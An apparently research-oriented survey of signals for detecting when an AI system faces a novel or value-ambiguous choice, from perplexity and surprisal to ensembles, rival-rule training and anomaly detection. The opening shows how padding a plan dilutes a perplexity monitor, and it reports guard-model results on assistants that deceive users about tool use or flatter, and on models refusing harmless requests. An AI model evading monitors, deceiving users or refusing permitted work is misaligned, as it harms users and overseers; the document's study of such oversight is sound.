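Suppose an AI system writes a plan of 200 tokens. Three of them make the plan unprecedented and have a surprisal of 8 nats each, while the other 197 average 2.5 nats. The average for the whole plan is 2.58 nats, which gives a perplexity of about 13.2. If all 200 tokens had averaged 2.5 nats, the perplexity would have been about 12.2. A harmless list of spare parts, full of serial numbers, might average 5 nats per token and have a perplexity of about 148. Any perplexity threshold low enough to flag the plan would also flag the list.

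The rise in perplexity from 12.2 to 13.2 is also small compared with the likely differences between ordinary plans. If their average surprisal has a mean of 2.5 nats and a standard deviation of 0.3, about 39 per cent of ordinary plans would have a higher perplexity than the unprecedented one.

The longer the plan, the less the three tokens matter:

| Length of plan | Perplexity without the three unusual tokens | Perplexity with them |
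|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 12.2 | 27.8 |
| 200 tokens | 12.2 | 13.2 |
| 2,000 tokens | 12.2 | 12.3 |

An AI system that added several pages of routine background would therefore make the three tokens almost impossible to detect this way, even if it wasn't trying to hide them.

Feng and colleagues found the same effect in MOOD, their benchmark of unsafe conversations. They examined the perplexity of individual tokens and saw that the detector worked well on extreme flattery, where many of the assistant's words are unusual. When an assistant deceived its user about software tools, only a few tokens were unusual, and averaging over the whole conversation diluted their effect. Adding perplexity to the guard model raised recall on flattery from 49.9 to 58.6 per cent, but lowered it from 2.8 to 0.1 per cent on conversations where the assistant hid its use of tools.

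An engineer who flagged texts for their most surprising token instead of their average surprisal would also flag many ordinary texts, because names, numbers and spelling mistakes are surprising too. If 1 per cent of the tokens in ordinary plans have a surprisal of 8 nats or more, and these tokens occur independently, about 87 per cent of ordinary 200-token plans would contain at least one, and about a third would contain three or more.

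The decisive words may not be surprising. In a biotechnology company's plan, "tissue" is an easy guess after "brain". A model that works from left to right also scores "teddy bears" before it reaches the words that reveal what the bears are made of. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) describes a way round this second problem, which is to give the model the whole sentence with one word missing and then measure how surprising that word is.

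Metaphors are a good test of new combinations, because a fresh metaphor can consist entirely of familiar words. "The committee marinated the report" is fresher than "The committee digested the report". Earlier research reported that surprisal correlates with people's ratings of metaphor novelty. Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, tested this on eight sizes of the Pythia language model at 154 stages of training. Word frequency alone predicted the ratings better than surprisal did. Surprisal may therefore have correlated with the ratings largely because it is higher for rare words, and that would not help detect an unprecedented option described in common ones.

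### Perplexity when the whole source changes

Perplexity can also fail when every text comes from an unfamiliar source. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, trained a model to summarise BBC news articles and used the perplexity of its summaries as a novelty score. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the score had an AUROC of 0.424, so these unfamiliar articles tended to score as less novel than the BBC's. The model sometimes summarised a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". This may partly explain the low perplexity, since stock phrases are easy to predict.

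The score did better on material less like news, with AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.91 on online discussions and casual conversations. But in a second experiment, with an English-to-French translation model, perplexity was worse than guessing on medical texts, film subtitles and writing about computers.

In the translation experiment, every method that Ren and colleagues tried failed to identify legal texts as out-of-distribution, including some that used the model's internal features. None had an AUROC much above 0.5. The legal texts shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set did, and they suggest that this overlap may explain the failure.

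### Teddy bears grown from brain tissue

In *Beyond the human training distribution*, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman imagine an option that is both unprecedented and hard to judge. A company trains an AI chief executive to maximise its share price, using examples of good and bad business decisions. The AI switches the company to making semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, that serve as companions and personal assistants. It hands out prototypes at the annual shareholder meeting.

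Everything happens as the AI planned. The public dislikes the teddies, the government bans further production and the company closes for good. But the shareholders now own the only teddies in existence, which gives them prestige. The teddies are also good listeners, and they run their owners' social media accounts and make them more popular.

Most of the words in the story are familiar. Companies often write about product launches, prototypes, shareholders and personal assistants, and medical researchers write about brain tissue. "Semi-sentient" is rare, but the AI could leave it out of its plan and write, "Each bear will contain nerve cells grown from human tissue, which will help it respond to its owner's moods." That sentence would fit into a company report. But the product has no precedent. It is a being that may have experiences, and a company makes it partly from human brain tissue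 for a customer to own.

Armstrong and Gorman separate two surprises in the plan. One is that the AI benefits the shareholders while their shares become worthless. They don't consider this a moral surprise, because someone could estimate what the teddies are worth to their owners and compare it with the money lost. The comparison might be difficult, but it raises no new moral question.

The teddies are also a surprise. Armstrong, the narrator, feels uncomfortable about the human brain tissue. But the teddies aren't human, and people already have relationships with less sentient beings, such as pets. He would want to know whether the teddies can suffer and what preferences they have, if any. He thinks he could end up supporting or opposing the AI's actions, depending on the circumstances.

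Some of this uncertainty is about facts. If tests proved that the teddies felt nothing, nobody would need to worry about their suffering. But if they had faint moods and preferences, people would still have to decide how much these count. People could own a teddy if past judgments about pets applied, but not if those about servants did. The choice is therefore underdetermined. Armstrong and Gorman add that a person's answer may depend on which comparison comes to mind first, or on how they heard the story.

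They invite readers with firmer views to adjust the story until it becomes ambiguous for them. Some adjustments would hardly affect a novelty score. If the plan said that the teddies "feel constant pain", most people would reject it at once. If it said "feel occasional boredom", many would hesitate. The two plans differ by two words and are equally unprecedented, but only the second raises an open value question.

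### Unlikely, impossible and unprecedented events

A language model might still learn enough about the world for its probabilities to distinguish strange events from ordinary ones, even when both are described in familiar words. Researchers have tested this by comparing the probabilities that models assign to sentences describing likely, unlikely and impossible events.

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested models on pairs of sentences with the same words in a different order, so that vocabulary alone couldn't distinguish them. In pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", five models gave the possible event a higher probability 93 to 98 per cent of the time. When both events were possible, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", they preferred the likelier one 74 to 84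 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for people. Their scores also changed when the researchers replaced words with synonyms, although the event stayed the same.

To test finer distinctions, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, wrote 70 phrases with several endings each. For example, someone could chill a drink using ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (inconceivable). Average surprisal rose in that order in all five neural language models they tested. A sixth model, which only counted word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text, couldn't separate the four categories. The neural models had therefore learned something about events beyond how often particular words occur together.

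This ability breaks down when the impossible event fits the topic better than the possible one. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared "The car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", which is odd but possible, with the same sentence ending in "brake", which is impossible but more closely related to cars. On pairs like this, every model tested gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. Larger models did no better, and in a family ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, none rose above chance at any point in training.

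The study covers only impossible events in which a lifeless object does something only a living thing can do. But it suggests a problem for the teddies too. If words that suit the topic lower the surprisal of an impossible event, they could also lower the surprisal of an unprecedented one.

A model's internal features can contain information that its probabilities obscure. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of sentences from different categories, such as probable and impossible, and averaged the difference between the model's features for the two. This average is a direction in feature space, and a new sentence's position along it indicates which of the two categories the sentence belongs to. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions distinguished every pair of categories tested at least as well as sentence probability did.

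Lepori and colleagues also used both methods to predict how many people would call an event possible. These are some of their results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Someone is about to... | People who said "possible" | Prediction from features | Prediction from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
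| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Sentence probability barely distinguished staying awake for five hours from staying awake for five years. The features did much better, and they also reflected people's disagreement about whether someone could stay awake for five days. But the dispute over assisted dying is a different kind of disagreement, because it is about whether a doctor should help.

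None of these experiments has a category for unprecedented events. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) makes the relevant distinction between attested events, which have happened, and plausible ones, which could. The teddies in the story belong between the improbable and the impossible:

| Event | Could it happen? | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
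| Chilling a drink with ice | Yes | Often |
| Chilling a drink with snow | Yes | Sometimes |
| Selling teddies grown from human brain tissue | Yes, in the story | No |
| Chilling a drink with fire | No | No |

An AI system choosing what to do needs to tell apart options that it could carry out, and it seldom has to rule out impossible ones such as chilling drinks with fire. The models that Kauf and colleagues tested were worse at comparing possible events than at ruling out impossible ones.

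When something happens for the first time, text also changes much less than the world does. No surgeon had transplanted a heart from one person to another until December 1967. The sentence "The surgeon gave her a new heart" was easy to understand before and after that date. A language model trained on books from 1966 might give it almost the same probability as one trained on books from 1968.

### Fiction, philosophy and the choice of reference

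Whether an option counts as new also depends on the examples a detector compares it with. The largest available collection is a language model's pretraining text. Lepori and colleagues point out that internet text overrepresents unlikely events and includes innumerable pages about imaginary worlds. *Frankenstein* describes a living being made from human remains, and *Pinocchio* describes a living toy. A model trained on both books, and on writing about them, may have features that make the teddies look fairly familiar. Armstrong and Gorman's post is also on the web, so newer models may have trained on a description of these very teddies, but this familiarity doesn't settle whether a company should make them.

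Philosophers have similarly written thousands of pages about whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway tram, although almost nobody has ever faced that choice. So a detector that used pretraining text as its reference would score the question as ordinary.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining probably covered some of the failures in their benchmark. But they argue that a guard model learns which behaviour is harmful from its later training, so a failure counts as out-of-distribution if it was missing from those later examples. By the same argument, a system should compare new options with the examples that taught it what people value.

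That reference would make the tram and the teddies look new, but it would do the same for countless harmless choices. Suppose an assistant learned its values from 100,000 rated conversations, none of which mentioned printers:

| Choice | Compared with pretraining text | Compared with the rated conversations | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a printer cartridge | Familiar | New | Settled |
| Pushing the man off the bridge | Familiar | New | Contested |
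| Selling the teddies | Partly familiar from fiction | New | Underdetermined |

A perfect novelty detector would flag all three choices if it compared them with the rated conversations, but at most the teddies if it compared them with pretraining text.

A detector can use both references at once. Ren and colleagues measured an input's Mahalanobis distance from the training data, then subtracted its distance from a broad collection of web text. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, this raised the AUROC from 0.651 to 0.828. The subtraction could also help with the list of spare parts, since serial numbers are unusual in both collections and much of their distance would cancel out. But printer cartridges are common on the web and missing from the rated conversations, so the combined score would make them stand out more.

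Armstrong and Gorman propose a different reference, the "human training distribution", which consists of the real and imagined situations about which people have firm or vague preferences. This is closer to what a system needs, because a story counts only if people formed a view about what happens in it. But it would include the man on the bridge, so a detector that used it would still miss that dispute. Nobody has a complete list of these situations, so an engineer would have to collect people's preferences before measuring how far an option is from the distribution.

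### Asking the model for a precedent

A capable language model can answer questions as well as assign probabilities to words, so an engineer could ask it whether an option has a precedent. If someone asked a good model whether any company had sold teddy bears grown from human brain tissue, it would probably answer no. The three decisive tokens wouldn't be averaged out, because the question would be about them.

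MOOD provides some support for asking a model. Feng and colleagues had a general-purpose model rate how well each conversation followed a set of written rules. This caught 14.7 per cent of the conversations with hidden tool use, more than any other method they tested, although it did poorly overall. They also asked the model how certain it was that the conversation complied. Combining this answer with the guard model raised average recall by 2.4 percentage points and flagged only 1.1 per cent of the harmless Swahili conversations. The gain in recall was smaller than with the Mahalanobis distance, but there were far fewer false alarms.

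The best evidence about novelty comes from scientific research, where developers already use language models to judge whether an idea is new. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid et al., 2026) tested six models on pairs of research ideas, one more original than the other. The more original ideas came from papers that scored highly at a conference and that reviewers praised for their novelty, and the less original ones came from rejected papers or an older language model. Small changes to the instructions had large effects. Telling a model that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not could change its verdict on more than half of the pairs. Accuracy shifted by more than 50 percentage points in some cases, and the same change to the instructions helped one model and hurt another.

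Giving the models related papers or more time to reason made little difference. The labels seem sound. A computer science professor who didn't know where the ideas came from checked 30 pairs, including 25 that the strongest model had got wrong, and agreed with every label.

Models are also reluctant to give extreme answers. Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, asked six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, to rate research ideas from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). The models mostly answered 3 or 4, and five of the six never correctly identified an idea that experts had rated 1 or 5. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) also found models reluctant to call an idea "not novel", and suggests that they try to find novelty even where there is none. An assistant with this habit would ask its user about routine matters such as printer cartridges.

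The models' reasons were better than their ratings. Schopf and colleagues found that the models mentioned 65 to 80 per cent of the known aspects that human experts had listed in their explanations. A simple classifier that the researchers trained on the internal features of several open models predicted the experts' ratings better than the models' stated answers did, but still not well.

Judging the novelty of research is harder than recalling whether a product has ever been on sale, because reviewers have to decide whether an idea is original enough to matter. *NovBench* (2026), which draws on 1,684 pairs of papers and reviews, also concludes that current models have a limited understanding of scientific novelty. A question about precedent can be much simpler, but even a reliable answer would depend on how someone described the option.

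Making a description broader can only add precedents, because every event that fits the narrow description also fits the broader one. No company has sold teddies containing human brain tissue, but companies have sold toys that respond to their owners and products that contain human cells. If the AI chief executive asked whether there was a precedent for "an interactive companion with a biological component", a model could truthfully answer yes.

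A narrower description has the opposite effect. Nobody has ever replaced this particular cartridge in this printer on this afternoon, so a model could correctly classify the choice as unprecedented. To avoid both problems, someone has to choose a description that includes only what people care about. The example of the licensed and experienced pilots raised the same difficulty.

An engineer could instead ask the model to list the closest precedents and what people decided about each. Models may be fairly good at this, judging by the reasons they gave about research ideas. For the new poison in the business partner's tea, the list would contain earlier poisonings, all of which people condemned. For the teddies, it would contain pets, which people may own, and servants, whom they may not. Both options are unprecedented, but the earlier judgments agree only in the case of the poison.

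## Signals that look for value ambiguity directly

Past judgments about pets and servants support different answers about the teddies. A system could look for that conflict instead of measuring how unusual an option is. The conflict might show up as rival rules that fit the same judgments, a spread of predictions within an ensemble, disagreement between separately trained models, or patterns inside a single model. Most of the evidence for these signals comes from tasks with a correct answer, so we know little about how well they work on value questions.

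Two earlier examples help show what each signal could find: the grandmother's newspaper, an underdetermined case, and letting dogs off the lead in Ashby, a contested one.

### Rival rules that fit the same judgments

Two rules that fit every past judgment can still give different answers about a new option. For example, "tanks" and "bright pixels" both fit the tank photographs but give opposite answers for a tank under cloud. A system that had both rules could stop and ask whenever they differed. Finding the second rule is difficult because training normally produces only one. Yudkowsky wondered whether a learner could block the concept it had already found and train again, to see whether it learned something substantially different, but he offered no algorithm for this.

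Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, described a working method with a similar aim, called DivDis. Suppose a classifier learns from photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. It could sort them by animal or by background and get a perfect score either way. DivDis gives the network two outputs, or heads, and trains both to fit the labels. It also uses a second set of photographs without labels, on which it trains the heads to make statistically independent predictions. It does this by minimising their mutual information,

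I = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

where a and b are the predictions of the two heads and the sum covers every pair of predictions.

If the unlabelled photographs show each animal equally often on each background, two heads that sort by background always agree, and their mutual information, I, is log 2 (about 0.69). If one head sorts by animal and the other by background, they agree half the time and I is 0. Rewarding disagreement alone would be less useful, because one head could still rely on the background and reverse the other's answers on the unlabelled photographs.

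A person then labels the photographs on which the heads disagree most, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right. One photograph of a cow in the desert could be enough to choose between the heads. In experiments where two cues matched perfectly in the training data, DivDis with 4 labels from the new setting outperformed two fine-tuning methods that used 128.

The method depends heavily on the unlabelled data. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared DivDis with D-BAT, which trains the second rule to disagree with the first on every unlabelled example. D-BAT did best when the two cues always conflicted in those examples, and DivDis did best when the cues were unrelated. Under other conditions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Searching for more than two rules brought no meaningful improvement.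 If the search misses the correct rule, a person choosing among the rules it found can't select it.

The house-sitter's robot could sort by handwriting or by type of paper. If its unlabelled photographs show handwriting only on writing paper, both rules sort them all the same way, and training can't separate the rules. A few photographs of shopping lists scribbled on newspapers would help, even without labels. The rules could then sort the grandmother's newspaper differently, and the robot would ask.

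This signal wouldn't detect the residents' dispute about dogs, because every rule that fits the training data well gives the same answer. That answer is 52 per cent support if Ashby's system learned from individual votes, or "allow" if it learned from majority verdicts.

### Concepts that break apart

Armstrong and Gorman treat rival rules as part of a wider problem they call model splintering, in which the features and concepts of one model of the world break down in another. Concept extrapolation means extending a concept to the new model, and it is called value extrapolation when the concept is a value, preference or goal.

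In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong gives the example of temperature, where the everyday idea of a hot day has led to two modern concepts, a quantity in physics and a sensation that neuroscientists study. He also argues that human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and other animals is relatively clear, and that extending them would be harder if Neanderthals had survived in large numbers.

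Armstrong also explains why a system can't simply list every rival rule. In his example, images of two stacked zeros have the label "zero", and images of two stacked ones have the label "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But each small piece of a digit could also separate the labels, so there are hundreds of possible rules. He suggests that new, unlabelled images can show which differences to consider. If many of them have a zero above a one, or the reverse, the system should treat the top and bottom digits as separate features.

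This narrows the search but doesn't ensure that the remaining differences matter. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that something in the world is always changing, such as the length of the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions. A rule that someone's preferences reverse once the blockchain reaches a certain length would fit all the past data. Armstrong replied that a system should ignore such a reversal unless something in the person's behaviour suggests it. He acknowledged that people use judgment to tell relevant changes from irrelevant ones. The circularity problem therefore returns, because a system would have to get that judgment from somewhere.

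Instead of asking, a system could pursue a cautious mixture of the rival goals. Armstrong notes that this is very difficult when the goals directly oppose each other. The robot can't both keep the newspaper and throw it out, though it could leave it in a drawer until the owner comes home.

### One question about a coin

In their paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Gorman and their colleagues tested concept extrapolation on the game with the moved coin. Their agent used ACE, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. It trained on standard levels, then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving rewards, and recorded the first 50 steps of each.

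ACE compared the recordings with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. The agent could then show a person an image typical of each, and the person's choice supplied one bit of information. After training on the chosen function for 100,000 steps, the agent played 50,000 new levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
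|---|---|
| Simple policy that keeps moving right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE agent pursuing the average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after a person chose the reward | 71.70% |

Compared with the simple policy, which collected its coins by accident, the standard agent gained 3.6 percentage points and the ACE agent gained 16.2 after one question. ACE also gave the person two specific goals to choose between, whereas a novelty flag shows only that something has changed.

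The ACE agent still missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels. The algorithm is also proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check how it found the two reward functions. The recordings came from levels where the coin and the wall were in different places, so the experiment doesn't show whether ACE would find the second function if moved coins were rare, or how often it would ask needless questions when the goal was clear.

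### Uncertainty within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of models that an engineer trains on the same data, usually from different random starting points. If Θ stands for the choice of model, the uncertainty of the group's average prediction splits into two parts, as Li and colleagues explain:

H(E[p(y | x, Θ)]) = E[H(p(y | x, Θ))] + I(Y; Θ).

Here H is entropy and E averages over the models. The first term on the right is aleatoric uncertainty, the average uncertainty of the individual models. The second term is epistemic uncertainty, the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model. It is high when each model is confident but the models give different answers.

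These invented ensembles have two models each, and the entropies are in bits:

| Choice | Predictions of the two models | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the grandmother's newspaper | 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Allow dogs, after training on individual votes | 0.52 and 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Allow dogs, after training on majority verdicts | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

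When the models learn from individual votes, total uncertainty is the same for the newspaper and the dogs, but its two parts distinguish the question the owner could settle from the one that divides residents. If the models learn only from majority verdicts, neither part reveals the dispute.

Li and colleagues found that epistemic uncertainty becomes less useful for detecting novelty as familiar data accumulate. They trained a classifier to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, using a probability distribution over its final-layer weights instead of a single set of weights. As they added training images, the distribution narrowed and detection worsened, approaching that of a single model. With unlimited familiar data, the distribution would collapse to a point, even though the classifier would still not have seen many kinds of object.

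When a choice is underdetermined, epistemic uncertainty should fall if someone has answered the question. If the owner tells the robot what to do with several annotated newspapers, the robot should become more certain about the next one. But examples that don't bear on the question can also reduce uncertainty.

Suppose a rule based on paper type gives each correct training label a probability of 0.99, and one based on handwriting gives it 0.98. If the rules start with equal weight, the odds in favour of the paper rule after n examples are (0.99/0.98)ⁿ. The odds are less than 3 to 1 after 100 examples but about 26,000 to 1 after 1,000. Epistemic uncertainty about the grandmother's newspaper falls from about 0.9 bits at the start to less than 0.001 bits after 1,000 examples, even if all of them were ordinary letters and newspapers.

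An ensemble can also fail to learn the rival rule at all. Lee and colleagues point out that every member has the same bias towards simple functions. If paper type is easier to learn than handwriting, ten models with different starting points could all judge the letter by its paper and recommend throwing it out.

### Disagreement between separately trained models

Models from different developers have less in common than the members of an ensemble. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used disagreement between such models to look for gaps in the written rules that developers train them to follow. They drew pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests that set the two values against each other. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph promising a company's board, without caveats,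 that moving to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs.

Researchers gave more than 300,000 requests to twelve models from four developers. For each of the two values in a request, they scored every answer from 0 (extremely opposes the value) to 6 (extremely favours it) and calculated the standard deviation of the scores. The larger standard deviation was the request's disagreement score. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement.

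The researchers usually treated a score of 1.5 or more as high. Six models at 2 and six at 5 would score 1.5, and eleven models at 0 and one at 6 would score about 1.7. A high score can therefore come from an even split or from one unusual model.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether disagreement predicts faults in OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave. Three language models judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the specification. By majority vote of the judges, all five models failed on 9.7 per cent of the requests with high disagreement, compared with 0.7 per cent of those with low disagreement.

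When models give very different answers to the same request and every answer breaks the rules, the rules may be at fault. Under OpenAI's specification, models had to assume that users have good intentions but also limit help that could cause harm. For some requests, both helping and refusing violated one of these principles.

The evidence for a link with value ambiguity is indirect, because no people voted on the requests. The judges also interpreted the specification differently, and each pair agreed on only 68 to 77 per cent of answers. The share of high-disagreement requests on which all five models failed rose from 9.7 to 49.4 per cent if an objection from any one judge counted as a failure.

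Models can also disagree when a request involves no value ambiguity. When asked to write code using "unsafe" types in the programming language Rust, an ordinary request for a programmer, larger models refused, while smaller ones correctly identified the request as harmless.

Models with similar training can also share a blind spot. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a violation of the specification, which required models to present views from any part of the spectrum of opinion. A critic could reply that factual accuracy should take priority. The two principles conflict on this request, but the disagreement score was low because the models all refused.

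The two-town argument also applies here, because general-purpose models with no information about local opinion would give the same answers about dogs in Ashby and in Barton. This signal is more promising in the newspaper case, because robots from different developers might have learned different rules. But if the developers all used the same photographs, the robots could all make the same mistake.

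### Directions for kinds of uncertainty

A model's internal features might contain signs of ambiguity that its answers don't. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) looks for four kinds of uncertainty in a language model's features while the model reasons: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty.

For each kind of uncertainty, they collect words that express it and words that express the corresponding certainty. They calculate the direction in the model's features that promotes each word in its output, then subtract the average direction for the certainty words from the average for the uncertainty words. After removing the overlap between the four resulting directions, they measure how closely the features at each token align with each direction.

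Two experiments suggest that the directions correspond to something in the model. In one, the researchers compared the features for pairs of prompts, where only one prompt in each pair involved a particular kind of uncertainty and neither named it. When they translated the differences back into words, conflicting evidence produced "controversial" and "contentious", and ambiguity produced "ambiguous". In the other, adding a direction to the features while the model was running could make it hesitate even over simple questions.

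Braun and colleagues also combined the directions into one score, multiplied it by the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions, and tested whether the product could identify wrong answers. Its AUROC averaged 0.711 across three open models and four sets of questions on mathematics, academic subjects and general knowledge, compared with 0.696 for the best competing method. Output length alone scored 0.686, since wrong answers tend to be longer. Among outputs of similar length, the AUROC for length fell to 0.524, while the product's fell only to about 0.69.

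These questions have correct answers, so the test doesn't show whether the direction for conflicting evidence responds to disagreement about values. Braun and colleagues warn that their method isn't a calibrated safety detector. If a language model had read both of the owner's instructions, its features might align with the ambiguity direction when it considered the newspaper. If it had read angry letters from Ashby's residents, the question about dogs might produce a high score for conflict. An engineer would need to test both guesses.

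Even if they proved correct, the score would miss any conflict that the model's features omit.

### Unusual reasons for a familiar output

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes checking whether a model produces an output for an unusual reason. Suppose a model predicts what cameras in a vault will show. In the training data, a diamond appears on camera because it is still in the vault. If a robber later swaps it for a fake between two frames of video, the pictures look the same but have a different cause. ARC hopes to explain, in terms of the model's internal workings, why the model normally predicts a diamond on camera, and then test whether that explanation also covers each new prediction.

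Let f(x) be a number that describes a property of the model's output. The test measures how much of the difference between f(x) and its average over the training data comes from the usual causes. The test can pass a strange input and fail an ordinary one. For example, the new vaccine might pass because the system recommends it, like older vaccines, for meeting the accepted standards in trials. The method would then avoid a false alarm that even a perfect novelty detector would raise.

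When ARC described the plan, it didn't yet have an adequate definition of "explanation". It also thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible.

Even a perfect version of the method could miss both of the running examples, because a model can settle an open value question for its usual reasons. The robot could throw out the grandmother's newspaper because newsprint goes in the bin, and Ashby's system could allow dogs off the lead because a majority voted for it. The method might detect the newspaper case if the robot had learned both rules and they cancelled out, so that something unusual, such as the colour of the ink, decided the outcome.

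### Where a novelty score can help

Engineers can test any of these signals on choices that people have labelled as open or settled, but the results may not hold for very different choices. A novelty score can flag choices unlike those they tested. Mukhoti and colleagues used feature density in a similar way, to decide whether to trust softmax entropy. The score should compare a choice with the signal's test cases, not with all of the model's training data.

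The warning doesn't have to trigger a question every time. Suppose the household assistant has a signal that flags 70 per cent of ambiguous choices and 5 per cent of settled ones, but engineers measured these rates only on familiar choices. The assistant faces 500 new choices, of which 50 are ambiguous. If the same rates hold for these, the signal leaves 15 ambiguous choices and about 428 settled ones unflagged, so about 3 per cent of the unflagged choices are ambiguous. If it flags none of the new choices, 10 per cent of the unflagged choices are ambiguous.

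The family could check a random 100 of the new choices that the signal did not flag. They would expect to find about 3 ambiguous ones if the signal still works and about 10 if it flags nothing. A working signal would also flag about 58 new choices, so they would answer fewer than 160 questions in total, instead of the 500 that a perfect novelty detector would trigger. For choices that could cause irreversible harm, they might still prefer to answer every question until the check is done.

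An engineer could also combine several signals and have the system ask for clarification whenever any of them flags a choice. Suppose four signals each detect half of the ambiguous choices and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the settled ones. If their errors are independent, the combination detects about 94 per cent of the ambiguous choices and wrongly flags about 19 per cent of the settled ones. But if all four miss the same half of the ambiguous choices, the combination detects only 50 per cent of them.

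Shared misses are likely when the signals depend on the same data, such as Ashby's majority verdicts.

A low novelty score is also only weak evidence that the other signals are reliable. If the robot's features omit handwriting, a score computed from them would not flag the grandmother's newspaper.
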